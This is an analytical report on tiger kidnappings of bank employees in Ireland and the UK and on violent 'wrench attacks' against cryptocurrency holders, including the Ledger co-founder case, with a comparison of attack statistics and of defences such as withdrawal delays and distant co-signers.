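In Belfast, either key holder could have stopped the theft at any point in the evening by refusing to cooperate, so the gang relied on its hostages to keep both men compliant for about eight hours after they had gone to work. In Tonbridge, the robbers needed Dixon's authority mainly to get through the entrance, because once inside they could control everyone with guns. A rule requiring approval from a second person in another building would therefore have been most useful there at the entrance.

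### Bank of Ireland, Dublin, February 2009

On the night of 26 February 2009, a 24-year-old junior employee of the Bank of Ireland was at his girlfriend's home in County Kildare. Six masked men with handguns seized his girlfriend, her mother and his five-year-old nephew as they arrived at the house. The gang held them all overnight, and one of the men hit the girlfriend on the head with a vase. Around dawn, gang members tied up the three hostages and drove them away. The gang gave the employee a photograph of the hostages at gunpoint and told him to bring cash from the bank's cash center on College Green, in central Dublin.

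He showed the photograph to his colleagues, who helped him collect about €7.6 million. He carried it out in four laundry bags, drove to a railway station and handed the money and his car to a gang member. He then went into a police station, and only then did the Garda Síochána, the Irish police, hear about the robbery. The hostages got free about an hour later.

Control Risks' warning about colleagues had appeared in print almost a year earlier. At College Green, the gang held hostages to coerce only one employee, but the colleagues could see it was a tiger kidnapping, and the photograph was enough to make them help. They were the second check on the money and were best placed to call the police before it left the building.

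The justice minister, Dermot Ahern, criticized the bank for not following the proper procedures, under which staff should have contacted the police before the money left. He also asked how a gang could obtain such a large sum by targeting one man. In a later answer to the Irish parliament, he called the procedures agreed between the police and the banks "detailed and all-encompassing", and said he had raised the size of the loss with the bank's chief executive, Richie Boucher. Boucher, who had been in the job for two days, wrote to all staff to remind them of the procedures.

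It's hard to judge how badly the staff failed, because the police kept the procedures secret for security reasons. Later in 2009 a member of the Oireachtas described one step, in which the duty manager was supposed to ring a set number that reached Garda command. But the same speaker asked whether gardaí had been given details of the agreed protocols, so the arrangements may have been less settled than the minister implied.

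Ahern told parliament that tiger kidnappings would stop only if they became unsuccessful, and that following procedures would protect employees in future. This makes sense as policy, but a manager looking at a photograph of a child at gunpoint has to think about that child. If he calls the police and the gang finds out, the hostages may suffer, while the benefit goes to future employees he may never meet. Following the procedure might also have helped the hostages by bringing in the police sooner, but the colleagues could not be sure of that, and the gang had given them a strong reason to doubt it.

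Ahern's question about the size of the loss is therefore more useful than his complaint about the missing call. If the bank had made it impossible for staff at College Green to release so much on their own, the colleagues wouldn't have had to choose between the rules and the hostages. The Oireachtas member who described the phone call also asked whether the banks had agreed on a limit to what one employee could take out.

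The Irish Times' *Third kidnapping this year involving B of I staff* describes the same thing happening to another Bank of Ireland employee later that year. Masked men seized her husband and two children, aged three and six, at their home in Lucan, near Dublin. She went to work as normal, left at midday and handed over a sum believed to be about €300,000. The six-year-old freed himself first and raised the alarm. The bank refused to say whether its staff had followed the protocols.

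### What happened to the employees afterward

Tiger kidnapping victims either don't return to work or need long-term counseling, according to IFSEC Insider, which lists panic attacks and agoraphobia among the common effects. That is probably too sweeping, since some victims may return to work without long-term counseling, and the account gives no figures. After the Northern Bank robbery, Kyran McMullan needed hospital treatment for hypothermia, cuts and bruises. Her captors had told her that they had got her once and could get her again.

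*Northern Bank trial witnesses deserve gratitude*, in The Irish Times, quotes Kevin McMullan telling the court that the robbery had "a devastating effect on our lives". He had just spent six days in the witness box recounting the crime, nearly four years after it happened. The Independent Monitoring Commission also counted other bank employees as secondary victims, because they now had reason to fear that a gang might target their own families.

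Ward also had to defend himself against a charge of robbery. 4NI's *Police release CCTV footage of Northern Bank raid* (2005) reports that in January 2005 the police released footage of the bank employee carrying the £1 million bag and appealed for witnesses. At that point they treated him as a coerced victim. In late November the police arrested Ward, and in December prosecutors charged him, alleging that he was the gang's "inside man" and that the kidnapping of his family was a sham. The bank dismissed him.

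Ward complained that the police had held him for longer than the gang had held his family. He also challenged how a judge had extended his detention after excluding him and his solicitor from about ten minutes of the hearing. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held in *Ward v Police Service of Northern Ireland* (2007) that the procedure was lawful.

The case against Ward depended heavily on the rota. The Irish Examiner's *Employee 'manipulated rota' to facilitate Northern Bank heist* reports that a prosecution witness told an earlier hearing the evidence was circumstantial, and that Ward was accused of manipulating the rota so that he would be on duty for the raid. But witnesses at the trial testified that other staff had played a central part in changing it. The Irish Times' *Prosecution service defends Northern Bank action* reports that the judge called the changes "a result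 of coincidence and chance".

In October 2008, a month into a trial expected to last three, the prosecution offered no further evidence. The judge found Ward not guilty on all three counts and called the decision to stop "fully justified and proper" (The Irish Times' *Trial for £26.5m robbery collapses*). The prosecution service maintained that it had been right to charge him on the evidence it had at the time. Ward's solicitor said the decision to charge him had ruined his client's life.

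### Why a coerced act can look like a willing one

Village's *'No evidence' against final man accused of Northern Bank robbery* reports that, before the trial, Ward's solicitor argued there was no evidence against Ward except that he worked for the bank and had moved the money into the van. This understated the prosecution's case, which also relied on the rota and on discrepancies in Ward's first statements. But the solicitor had identified the basic difficulty that a coerced employee and a willing accomplice open the same doors with the same keys and look much the same on footage.

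The gang also demands that the employee look willing. McMullan had to deceive the guards so that nobody would stop the van, and the better he acted, the less evidence of duress he left. At Tonbridge, Dixon pressed the button to open the gate without being asked. Someone who saw only that part of the footage and didn't know his wife and child were in the lorry outside might take him for one of the robbers. He had good reason to hurry, since a delay or a struggle could have got his family killed.

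Other details can support either story. In Belfast, the two employees were at first supposed to take turns phoning the gang every hour, but Ward ended up making all the calls. McMullan testified that Ward told him the gang had decided this because McMullan would have had to go outside to get a signal. Someone who already suspects Ward could take this as a sign that he was the gang's contact inside the bank, but it also fits a frightened junior employee passing on another order.

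Police have to consider whether a hostage was really threatened, because gangs do recruit insiders, and an accomplice could stage a kidnapping to give himself an alibi. At Tonbridge, a gang member had taken a job at the depot and filmed it with a hidden camera. A court later sentenced him to 20 years. In January 2010, Irish police arrested an unnamed bank employee on suspicion that the College Green robbery had been an inside job.

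Evidence that the coercion was real is mostly in places where the bank has no cameras. The gang makes its threats in an employee's home, and often the only witnesses are the hostages, whom the police may suspect of lying to protect a relative. The Belfast gang removed traces that could identify it, including evidence that might have supported its victims. IFSEC Insider reports that gangs deprive victims of sleep to make them cooperate. An honest victim who has spent a night under threat and the next day pretending nothing was wrong may well get times and details wrong, as a liar might.

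Some official definitions make the confusion worse. Bunn and Sagan quote International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines that define an insider as an adversary with authorized access, and an adversary as someone who performs or attempts a malicious act. Bunn and Sagan object that people can do great damage without malice. Their examples are of bad judgment, but the same objection applies to coercion. Under the agency's wording, a key holder who empties a vault to save a child isn't an insider threat, even though the loss is the same.

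The duress signal that Control Risks recommended could stop a theft, and it would also record at the time that the employee was unwilling. But the employee would have to send it while the gang still held the hostages. McMullan had two panic buttons in his house, and he believed his wife would die if anything went wrong.

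## How crypto holders are forced to transfer money, and the Ledger case

In a tiger kidnapping of a bank employee, the gang had to let him go to work and rely on his fear for the hostages to keep him obedient all day. Attackers who want cryptocurrency can avoid this, because an owner can transfer a large sum from a phone in front of them. Many still hold one person and demand a ransom from another who remains free, as David Balland's kidnappers did. The method affects whose authorization the attackers need and how much time the police have to intervene.

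### The abduction of David Balland and his partner

Early on 21 January 2025, kidnappers seized Balland, 36, and his partner at their home in Méreau, a village near Vierzon in central France. The Spanish Eye's *Kidnapper who helped chop a crypto boss's finger off* (2026) describes three gunmen in balaclavas. Strauss, citing a press conference by the Paris prosecutor, Laure Beccuau, reports in *Kidnapped co-founder of French crypto firm Ledger had his hand mutilated* that the kidnappers drove the couple to two separate addresses. They held Balland in Châteauroux, about 45 minutes' drive to the south.

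The kidnappers contacted another of Ledger's co-founders and demanded a ransom in cryptocurrency. Beccuau called it a large sum but gave no figure, and Ledger declined to say which co-founder was contacted. Free Malaysia Today's *French police arrest 10 over crypto executive’s kidnapping* (2025), an AFP news agency report, cites a source close to the case who identified him as Éric Larchevêque. He received the demand with a video showing Balland's mutilated finger, and alerted the police. The commonly cited ransom figure of €10 million comes from the newspaper Le Parisien, according to ForkLog. The money was to go to accounts in Morocco, according to *Ledger Co-Founder Freed After Kidnappers Demand Crypto Ransom*.

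Reports differ on when the kidnappers cut off the finger. If the video prompted Larchevêque to call the police, the injury came before any negotiation. But DL News' *Ledger co-founder kidnapped and freed in France*, citing Le Monde, says the kidnappers cut off the finger and sent the video after the full ransom failed to arrive. In that version, they maimed Balland while investigators were stalling, which would make the delay look much more harmful.

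The police ran the negotiations with help from the GIGN, the gendarmerie's elite tactical unit, and let Larchevêque send part of the ransom. They hoped this would keep the kidnappers talking and help locate them. Le Monde put the payment at one bitcoin, then worth about $105,000, but *Ledger Co-Founder Freed After Kidnappers Demand Crypto Ransom* reports almost €3 million, about 30 times as much. The bitcoin may have been a first installment, though that is a guess. Beccuau said only that the co-founder's side had paid part of the ransom and that the authorities had traced, frozen and seized nearly all of that money.

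On Wednesday the police stopped a stolen car they suspected was linked to the kidnapping. They arrested the driver and used his phone to find another phone in Châteauroux. More than 90 GIGN officers took part in the operation there, which freed Balland that night and led to two arrests.

His partner was still being held elsewhere, and her captors might have harmed or moved her if they heard about the rescue. The authorities had asked the press to publish nothing, but a local outlet had already reported the abduction, and several social media accounts had named Larchevêque as the victim. French Tech Journal reports that investigators traced her through surveillance footage and phone records. On Thursday afternoon they found her in the trunk of a car in Étampes, south of Paris, tied up but uninjured. By then the search had involved 230 police officers and gendarmes.

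### The prosecutions

The police arrested nine men and a woman, aged 20 to 40. Beccuau said that most of them were already known to police, but none for organized crime. Six of the men and the woman were soon charged with abduction, detention, and torture or acts of barbarity to force compliance with an order, which can carry a life sentence. According to The Brussels Times' *France* (2025), five of the seven were between 20 and 25, and all seven went into pretrial detention. Sifted's *Ledger founder David Balland released after kidnapping in France* (2025) notes that the other three were released without charge.

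Another suspect, a 26-year-old man already in jail over a different kidnapping, was charged in the Balland case on 10 April 2025, according to Particle.news' *Suspect Indicted in High-Profile Kidnapping of Ledger Co-Founder*. That June, Moroccan police arrested the alleged organizer, 24-year-old Badiss Mohammed Bajjou, in Tangier. France had sought him through an Interpol red notice, according to Agence France-Presse's *Suspected mastermind of French crypto kidnappings held in Morocco* (2025).

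Morocco tried Bajjou, who also has Moroccan nationality, instead of extraditing him. The Tangier Court of Appeal sentenced him to 25 years on 21 May 2026, according to SendTech Times' *Moroccan Court Sentences Crypto Kidnapper to 25 Years*. Yabiladi, relying on the local outlet Tanja7, reports that the court convicted him over the kidnapping and torture of Balland and others. The offenses included attempted premeditated murder and drug trafficking, and the court ordered him to pay each victim one million dirhams. These accounts are second-hand and spell his name differently. Moroccan courts of appeal also hold first trials for serious crimes, so he may still have been able to challenge the verdict.

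One member of the crew, a 24-year-old Frenchman, had escaped to Spain. The Civil Guard traced him to the Valencia region, where he was living quietly with his partner and a friend in apartments paid for with a fourth person's bank card. The three moved to Seville and Cádiz, and in March 2026 officers arrested him in Benalmádena, on the Costa del Sol. They came in large numbers in case his organization tried to free him. DL News' *Police arrest suspect in Ledger founder kidnapping case* reports that a court in Fuengirola was arranging his extradition at a French judge's request. The Civil Guard said French authorities had now identified and arrested every member of the gang. The reports of his arrest mention no trial in France.

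### Why the case was a ransom kidnapping

Balland had not worked at Ledger since 2021 and was running a virtual reality start-up in Vierzon. The prosecutor's statements and the press reports describe a demand for money and mention no demand for access to Ledger's systems or its customers' wallets. Such access would have been less useful than it sounds, because Ledger's customers keep their own private keys, so an executive can't normally move their coins by approving a transfer.

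The kidnappers needed authorization from Larchevêque, or from whoever controlled the money he could raise. Balland was in effect the proxy target. DL News describes the violence as an attempt to make Balland "or his acquaintances" pay, so the kidnappers may also have tried to get his own coins. But if he had been able to send €10 million himself, they would have had little reason to contact anyone else.

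The case is therefore good evidence that an attacker can choose a victim who has no power over the money, as long as someone with that power cares what happens to the victim. Here, the two were former colleagues. The case does not prove that violence against a security executive can give an attacker access to a security company.

Relying on Larchevêque also weakened the kidnappers' position, because he was free. He could call the police and follow their advice about what to pay, and he did both within two days. The Belfast key holders had also left their captors' sight and could have called the police, but only from inside a bank that the gang might have been watching.

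### When the owner is in the room

In September 2025, two armed brothers from Texas took a family hostage at home in Grant, Minnesota, and over more than nine hours forced the father to transfer over $8 million in cryptocurrency. According to the federal charges, one brother guarded the wife and son while the other drove the father to the family's cabin, about three hours away, to access more of his cryptocurrency. The son managed to call the police. Sentencing took place in October 2026.

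This was close to a tiger kidnapping, with a captive family and a man sent to fetch the money, but the father owned the money and one of the attackers could stay beside him throughout. He had no employer whose rules might have limited the loss. He kept his holdings in more than one place, which slowed the attackers down because they had to split up and spend hours on the road. This gave the son his chance, but it also kept the family at gunpoint for longer.

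In a British case in March 2026, attackers got about three times as much, using physical force to make a cryptocurrency holder known online as Sillytuna surrender about $24 million. That was roughly a fifth of the worldwide exposure CertiK recorded for that half-year. The coins were aEthUSDC, a token that represents dollar-pegged coins deposited with a lending service. CertiK classes the case as a physical assault and mentions no hostage or ransom demand. Few details are public, but by CertiK's account the attackers needed only one person to give in.

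The Block reports a smaller French case that month, in which attackers got about €900,000 in bitcoin from a couple in Le Chesnay-Rocquencourt, near Paris. The attackers posed as police, as others had in Belfast and Tonbridge, and used violence to make the couple transfer the coins, then left. CertiK had seen no report that the coins were recovered.

In all three cases, the attackers had the person who could authorize the transfer in front of them. CertiK warns that attackers in that position can make the victim unlock a hardware wallet, or use the victim's phone to pass a fingerprint or face check.

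### When the payer is somewhere else

In April 2026, kidnappers in Malaysia seized a South Korean on the road from Genting Highlands, a hill resort, to Kuala Lumpur. They held the victim for four days at a property in Melaka and demanded a ransom of 10 million USDT from the family, who paid 3 million. The authorities recovered 2.46 million of it and arrested three South Korean suspects, so the kidnappers kept at most 540,000 USDT, about a twentieth of their demand.

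The captive may not have owned any cryptocurrency, but that hardly mattered because the family had to pay the ransom. USDT was just a convenient way to receive it across borders.

In France in September 2026, attackers held the children of someone who worked in crypto. The children couldn't be expected to know a seed phrase or sign a transfer, so they were useful to the attackers only as a way to threaten their parent.

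Kidnappers can also use an adult relative to force a payment. In May 2025, four masked men took a crypto entrepreneur's father off a Paris street in front of witnesses. They held him in a house in Essonne, south of the city, and cut off one of his fingers. Fortune (2025) reports that they sent his son a video of the injury and demanded a ransom. The police freed the father after two days and arrested seven people. The Brussels Times' *Extortionists chop off finger of entrepreneur's father in Paris* (2025) reports that the demand was for €5 to €7 million and that the family paid nothing. The family also said they had received threats before the kidnapping.

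Some kidnappers want access to cryptocurrency instead of a payment. DL News describes a case near Paris in which a woman answered a video call, apparently from her boyfriend, and saw a stranger. He told her to hand over €5,000 in cash and the private keys to a Ledger hardware wallet that supposedly held cryptocurrency. The captors released the boyfriend later that day in Créteil. The woman was closer to a courier than a payer, because she could be useful to the captors without owning any coins if she could get the keys.

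### Why attackers go after relatives

By Chainalysis' count, attackers seized someone other than the crypto holder in 25 to 30% of cases by early 2026, and in over 40% in France. Their reason for doing so is less obvious than with bank staff, since a crypto holder can transfer the money in front of them.

These percentages come from small numbers. Chainalysis had logged 30 French cases for 2026 by mid-year, and if the French share applies to those, it represents about a dozen attacks. A few more or fewer cases would change the percentage noticeably.

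The figures may also understate how often attackers use families, because they cover only attacks that targeted relatives instead of the holder. A count like this might leave out the Minnesota case, in which the attackers held the father along with his wife and son. It might also leave out an attack in northwest France in April 2026, when armed intruders tied up a mother, her two children and two grandparents for hours and forced a transfer of about $820,000.

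CertiK offers two explanations for the trend. Relatives usually take fewer precautions than the holder and have more predictable routines, so they are easier to catch. A holder who might accept some danger to protect a fortune will also usually give in when a partner or child is at risk. CertiK has no data on the second point, but the bank cases support it, since McMullan and Dixon both complied and the money wasn't even theirs.

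A third possible reason is that the holder may be unable to pay on the spot. In the Yonne, the seven-day delay turned a forced transfer into a ransom kidnapping and moved the danger from the man who owned the money to his partner and an 11-year-old.

That is a serious drawback of time locks, and advice to use them should mention it. But the kidnappers were also in a much worse position, because they now had to guard two people, keep in touch with the father and stay hidden for a week. Parquet de Paris reports that they sent him videos showing that his family were in a hotel room. About a hundred gendarmes were looking for them, and the kidnapping was over in less than 24 hours. The only gains the prosecutor listed were what the kidnappers had taken from the house, including €10,000 in cash, some jewelry, small silver bars and a gun.

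### Isolation and haste

According to CertiK, attackers who control a victim try to shorten the time for decisions and stop the victim from consulting anyone. They may take phones, separate family members and escalate threats until the victim unlocks a wallet.

Attackers benefit from acting quickly because a transfer from a self-held wallet is usually final. They need to keep the victim frightened only until the network records the transfer, and if the victim calls for help a minute later, the coins are already gone.

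A longer kidnapping also puts the attackers at greater risk of being caught, because it produces more leads and requires more people on their side to behave sensibly under stress. Balland's kidnappers used at least two hiding places, several vehicles and a number of phones. The police needed only one useful lead, which they found in a stolen car on the second day. Large demands also increase this risk, because few people can raise €10 million overnight, so kidnappers who ask for that much must either wait or settle for less. Kidnappers in Malaysia settled for 30% of their demand.

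Isolating a victim keeps away people who could interfere. A friend can call the police, as the father's friend did in the Yonne. A second signer can refuse, and someone who isn't being held at gunpoint is more likely to ask whether paying will end the attack. The attempt on Pierre Noizat's family in Paris failed because his daughter fought back and passers-by joined in. Home invasions appeal to attackers partly because there are no passers-by to intervene.

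An isolated victim also can't check what the attackers say. A husband in one room doesn't know what is happening to his wife in another, so the attackers can use a threat without carrying it out. This may spare some victims an injury, but it also makes it very hard for families to keep an earlier agreement to refuse a demand.

CertiK recommends withdrawal delays and distant co-signers, which make it harder for attackers to succeed by rushing and isolating a victim. A spouse in the same house would be a poor co-signer, because attackers who break in could capture both signers at once. CertiK also advises that an emergency freeze not depend only on the person under threat.

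### Freezing and recovering the money

After his release, Balland added "Fingers: 9/10" to his X profile. He also shared a screenshot of his captors' wallet, which, according to ForkLog, showed 27 failed attempts to move the money out.

Judging by the failures, at least part of the ransom was probably in a dollar-pegged token such as USDT or within reach of an exchange. The companies that issue these tokens can block an address, which stops the tokens there from being moved, and an exchange can freeze a customer's account. Nobody can block an ordinary bitcoin wallet whose owner has the private key. A ransom that could be blocked or frozen would fit the report of a payment of almost €3 million better than the report of a single bitcoin.

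A freeze has to come before the thieves convert the money. In the Ledger case, the police knew about the payment before Larchevêque made it and could follow it from the first minute. When someone is forced to transfer money at home, the police usually learn of it only once the victim is free to call them, and by then the attackers may have a long head start. CertiK describes an alleged laundering route for the Sillytuna money that crossed several blockchains and ended in Monero, a cryptocurrency designed to hide who is paying whom. Investigators have little chance of freezing the money once it has been converted to Monero.

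Ransom kidnappers therefore seem more likely to lose the money afterwards than attackers who force a transfer and leave. But the evidence is only two well-documented recoveries, and police have good reason to publicize their successes. A family that paid quietly and got nothing back might never appear in any report.

The police also have to decide when to freeze a ransom. If they freeze it while the kidnappers still have a hostage, the kidnappers may notice that they can't move the money and take revenge, but if the police wait until the hostage is safe, the money may be gone. In Malaysia, the freeze came after the family had paid for their relative's release. In the Ledger case, it isn't clear from public accounts whether the 27 attempts came before or after the rescue.

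These recoveries matter more to organizers than to crews. An organizer loses nearly all of the ransom if an issuer blocks the address, while a crew member on a fixed fee may be paid the same either way. A freeze can therefore make the next kidnapping less attractive to the person who would pay for it, but it doesn't help the current victim, whose captors still expect to keep the money.

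## How often these attacks happen and how often they succeed

Irish police recorded six tiger kidnappings in 2009, the highest total in their figures for 2005 to 2010. French authorities recorded 77 attacks on crypto holders and people close to them in the first half of 2026. The gap is smaller after adjusting for population. Ireland had about 4.5 million people, so six cases is 1.3 per million in a year. The French attacks amount to an annual rate of about 2.3 per million, although that figure includes failed attempts.

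### Bank kidnappings in the official figures

In an answer to the Oireachtas (2010), the Irish justice minister listed one tiger kidnapping in 2005, two in 2006, three in 2007, one in 2008 and six in 2009. A later answer to the Oireachtas (2010) gave one, four, one, one and six for the same years, and five more for 2010 up to 14 November. Both lists add up to 13 for 2005 to 2009. The later figures cover cases involving staff of financial institutions or their relations, but a narrower definition can't explain why the count for 2006 rose from two to four. Perhaps someone moved two cases from 2007 to 2006. With so few crimes, such a correction is enough to remove the steady rise between 2005 and 2007. The jump in 2009 is more reliable because the number stayed high the next year.

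People who followed the news could easily have thought the crime was much more common than it was. RANE wrote of several cases in Ireland within a few weeks in 2006, a year for which the official lists show two or four. Its example was from County Tyrone in Northern Ireland, which the Irish police's figures don't cover. Cases also cluster, so a politician who described three kidnappings in three weeks as one a week would be right for that month but would greatly overstate the rate for the year.

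IFSEC Insider gives seven reported cases in the UK in 2001 and 20 in 2006. It calls this a 100% increase, but the number nearly tripled. The figures leave out plots that gangs abandoned while still watching their targets. Over the same period, gangs moved from pretending to hold a hostage to actually taking one, and some began to target fast food chains and busy shops.

It is even harder to find out how often the gangs got their money. The Irish police had a policy of not disclosing the sums taken, so their figures don't show whether the gang in a given case got any money. The gangs in the famous bank cases did, but those cases are famous largely because of the amounts taken.

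### Why the counts of wrench attacks differ

The price-tracking site COIN360 reports that CertiK counted 72 wrench attacks worldwide in 2025, up 75% from the year before, which implies 41 in 2024. CertiK counted 52 in the first half of 2026, up from 39 in the first half of 2025. The whole increase came in the first quarter, which had 35 attacks, up from 22. The second quarter had 17 in both years.

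Other bodies arrive at different numbers for 2026 because they count different things over slightly different periods.

| Who counts | What they count | Worldwide | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| CertiK | Publicly reported attacks that the firm could verify | 52 to the end of June | 33 |
| Chainalysis | Publicly known attacks, including failed ones | 46 to late June | 30 |
| French judicial police | Crypto-related incidents | Not covered | 41 to the end of March |
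| French organized-crime prosecutors | Crypto-related kidnapping cases | Not covered | 47 to late April |
| French interior ministry | Confinement, abduction, extortion and attempts at these | Not covered | 77 to the end of June |

The two firms' counts are fairly close. The ministry's count is more than twice as high as either because the police hear about attacks that never reach the press. Official counts in other countries would probably be higher than the public ones too. France accounts for about two-thirds of the attacks in both firms' data, but that share may be too high because, as CertiK notes, European cases tend to get more press coverage and leave more court documents.

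The firms also classify the attacks differently, which mostly explains their apparent disagreement about which type is most common. In CertiK's data, home invasions rose from one in the first half of 2025 to 20 a year later, making them the largest category. Chainalysis ranks kidnappings first, at 52% of cases against 37% for home invasions, but according to The Block it acknowledges that other trackers would class about six of its kidnappings as home invasions. Moving those six gives about 23 home invasions and 18 kidnappings, close to CertiK's 20 and 16.

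By early December 2026 nobody seemed to have published a total that ran past June. RTL's *Dans l'enfer des cryptorapts*, a radio series page, counts 147 kidnappings and attempts in France since 2023. The page is undated, but its count is only 12 above the one the authorities reported in late April, so it probably dates from May or June. Cases from early in the year were still developing in the autumn. *Une famille ligotée chez elle pour un code crypto* (Loupia, 2026) reports that police detained seven people in late November over an attack near Le Mans on 8 January, when five men held a couple and their three children for 40 minutes to get an access code.

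### What the French figure of 45 covers

The French interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, announced the 77 attacks to an industry association on 30 June 2026, and accounts of the speech compare them with an earlier figure of 45. *Crypto-kidnappings* (Bayard, 2026) gives 45 as the total for all of 2025, which would mean that attacks in 2026 were running at more than three times the previous year's rate. CertiK gives it as the total for the first half of 2025, which would mean a rise of 71%.

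Bayard's account is the French one and is unambiguous, but the minister's quoted words cover only the 77. The prosecutors' figures also make 45 look too low for a full year. DL News reports that they had three cases in 2023, 18 in 2024 and 272% more in 2025, which makes 67. Adding the 47 from early 2026 gives 135, which matches the total the authorities announced for the period since 2023. A ministry count that includes extortion and failed attempts should not be a third lower than the prosecutors' count of kidnappings for the same year.

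The half-year reading fits better, but if 45 of the 67 cases fell in the first half of 2025, only 22 fell in the second, which is surprisingly few just before the surge. It's safer to measure growth without the 45. The prosecutors' 47 cases in less than four months are a little more than double their 2025 rate.

Political claims can understate a rise in attacks as well as exaggerate it. In *Réponses face aux chantages liés aux cryptomonnaies*, a February 2026 written question to the interior minister, the French MP Lechanteux put the number of attacks at about 40 in 2024 and about 60 in 2025. The 2025 figure is close to the prosecutors' figure, but the 2024 figure is more than twice theirs, so Lechanteux made the rise look much smaller than it was while demanding firmer action. The 40 may be CertiK's worldwide total of 41, but this is a guess.

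### Money demanded and money obtained

CertiK's figure of $124.1 million for the first half of 2026 is recorded exposure, the sum of stolen coins, ransom demands, partial payments, and money that the authorities froze or recovered. A $10 million ransom demand can therefore add $10 million to the total even if the gang gets nothing.

According to Chainalysis figures reported by The Block, attackers obtained more than $30 million by mid-2026, while the total including failed demands and blocked or recovered transfers was $107 million. The $107 million total is the figure comparable to CertiK's.

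CertiK's exposure figure was almost 12 times as high as a year earlier, but the earlier figure of $10.5 million looks incomplete. The €10 million reportedly demanded for David Balland would account for nearly all of it, and the kidnappers of another entrepreneur's father demanded at least €5 million that May. CertiK may have left out one or both demands, so the increase is not good evidence that the crime became 12 times as costly.

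| Year | Obtained by attackers | Total including failed and reversed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Less than $58 million | $316 million |
| 2025 | $58 million | $180 million |
| 2026, to mid-year | More than $30 million | $107 million |

These are Chainalysis' figures. The first entry follows from its description of 2025 as the record year. In 2024, two-thirds of attempts led to some payment, but attackers obtained less than 19% of the money at stake, presumably because they demanded far more than most victims could or would pay. In 2026 they obtained about 28%.

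That improvement may be due to one victim. If Chainalysis included the $24 million that attackers took from Sillytuna in March, the other attacks that half-year brought in just over $6 million combined. The average loss per attack is therefore a poor guide to a typical loss.

### Nine years of attacks in the press

Ordekian and colleagues did the most careful study of how wrench attacks turn out. They combined three kinds of evidence because each misses cases that another might catch. They looked separately at the preparation, the attack itself and what happened afterward.

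The researchers sought interviews with academics and industry experts, then with 98 people who had attended an information security conference. Ten agreed to talk. Six of them were victims or had a direct connection to one, and together they described 11 attacks. Every victim had signed up as an expert and mentioned being a victim only during the interview. An appeal on Bitcointalk, the largest cryptocurrency forum, produced eight comments and no volunteers.

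The team also searched 37 online forums. They found no reports of wrench attacks in about 110 million posts on 36 underground forums, where they might have expected criminals to discuss such attacks. Among 45 million posts on Bitcointalk, a machine-learning classifier picked out 672 about wrench attacks, but only three were victims' own accounts.

The news articles provided most of the cases. The team started from a list kept by Jameson Lopp, a cryptocurrency security expert, and added two articles found through Bitcointalk. The 146 articles dated from December 2014 to October 2023 and covered 147 incidents, of which 105 met the team's definition. These included 38 burglaries, 24 kidnappings and 23 robberies. Six cases were mainly murders.

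Seventy of the 105 attacks succeeded, 29 failed, and the outcome of six was unknown. (The study's table lists 29 failures, but its text gives 28.) The success rate was 71% among attacks with a known outcome. The rate for all 105 is between 67% and 72%, depending on how the other six ended.

This success rate covers only attacks that reached the press and then Lopp's list, so it could be too high or too low. The press may not report a street robbery that the victim fights off, and leaving out such failed attacks would make the rate too high. Victims who pay and keep quiet are also missing, which would make it too low.

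### Attacks that victims don't report

Victims told the police about only two of the 11 attacks described in the interviews. Some were afraid that a report would expose them as cryptocurrency owners and attract more attackers. Others feared trouble from the same offender or doubted that the police would take them seriously. One victim who reported being held at gunpoint said the authorities ignored the case from the start. CertiK also lists tax exposure and damage to reputation as reasons victims don't report attacks.

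Eleven cases are too few to estimate precisely how many attacks go unreported. If victims everywhere reported two attacks in 11, the true number would be five or six times the police count. But even with a random sample of that size, the true reporting rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 50%, and these volunteers were not a random sample. More than half of the incidents they described were blackmail or verbal abuse, which people are probably less likely to report than being tied up at home overnight. Several also dated from bitcoin's early years, when the police took less interest.

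The police probably learn of a much larger share of violent attacks in France in 2026. The government has invited people in the crypto sector to register for a direct emergency contact, and 724 had done so by the end of June, according to Bayard. Better reporting makes the official count rise faster than the actual number of attacks, so some of the growth since 2024 may reflect attacks that victims would not have reported before.

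### Why fewer attacks led to a payment in 2026

Chainalysis counted 46 attacks up to late June 2026, of which 12 (26%) led to a payment. The rate in the older study was 71%. Sampling error alone would allow roughly 15% to 40% for the 2026 rate and 60% to 80% for the older one, so the gap is too large to be chance.

Different definitions explain only part of the gap. Ordekian and colleagues counted obtaining the means of access as a success, and attackers demanded this in 30 of their cases. Even if all 30 counted as successes and none produced any money, 40 of the 99 attacks (about 40%) would still have produced money, well above 26%.

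The older attacks also differed in kind, since about a quarter of them happened around face-to-face trades, where the attacker knew the victim had coins and was ready to send them. Even if all 25 of these attacks succeeded, the success rate for the rest would be about 61%.

Chainalysis' own figures are better evidence of a real change, because the firm presumably applied much the same rules each year. According to The Block, 67% of attempts led to a payment in 2024 and 49% in 2025, before the share fell to 26%. The 2024 figure is close to the older study's result, which suggests the rate was fairly stable for a decade and then dropped within two years.

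Successful attacks may have stayed about as frequent since 2024 while failed ones rose sharply. Applying Chainalysis' success rates to CertiK's worldwide counts gives about 27 successes and 14 failures in 2024, 35 successes and 37 failures in 2025, and 14 successes and 38 failures in the first half of 2026. These estimates are rough because they combine two firms' data.

More press coverage could explain part of that pattern, since a botched break-in that a local paper would have ignored in 2022 became national news in France after the Balland case. It can't be the whole explanation, because the prosecutors don't depend on newspapers for their cases and their count more than doubled too.

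Chainalysis attributes the falling success rate to the French wave, in which more numerous and less selective attackers replaced the well-informed ones of earlier years. A crew that ties up the wrong family will fail however frightened the family is. France had 30 of the 46 attacks. If attacks elsewhere still succeeded at the 2025 rate of 49%, they produced about eight of the 12 payments, and only four came from the 30 French attacks. That French success rate of about 13% is low but believable, given how many crews picked the wrong person or got caught. If attacks elsewhere had succeeded at the 2024 rate of 67%, only one French attack could have succeeded, but The Block describes two. The French wave could therefore explain the fall from 2025 to 2026, but some of the earlier fall must have another cause.

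The police probably helped lower the success rate. According to Bayard, Nuñez said that some of the 200 arrests came before an attack. Bayard also mentions a victim in the Somme who used the emergency number and whose attackers were in custody within hours. Rescuing a hostage before the family pays lowers the success rate, though arrests after a payment don't. Most of Chainalysis' 2026 cases were kidnappings, which give the police more time to intervene than a forced transfer does.

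There is little evidence that holders now protect their coins better. Exchange delays stopped two transfers in the older study, and a seven-day delay frustrated the attackers in the Yonne. Nobody appears to have counted how many holders use delays or multi-signature wallets, so it's unclear whether the use of these protections grew enough between 2024 and 2026 to affect the rate.

Some payments may also be missing from the data. Families have reasons to hide a ransom, and police may withhold details during an investigation. For the 2026 rate to match the 2025 rate, about ten of the 34 attacks without a known payment would have to involve a secret one. That seems like a lot, but the 26% rate will probably rise a little as cases reach court.

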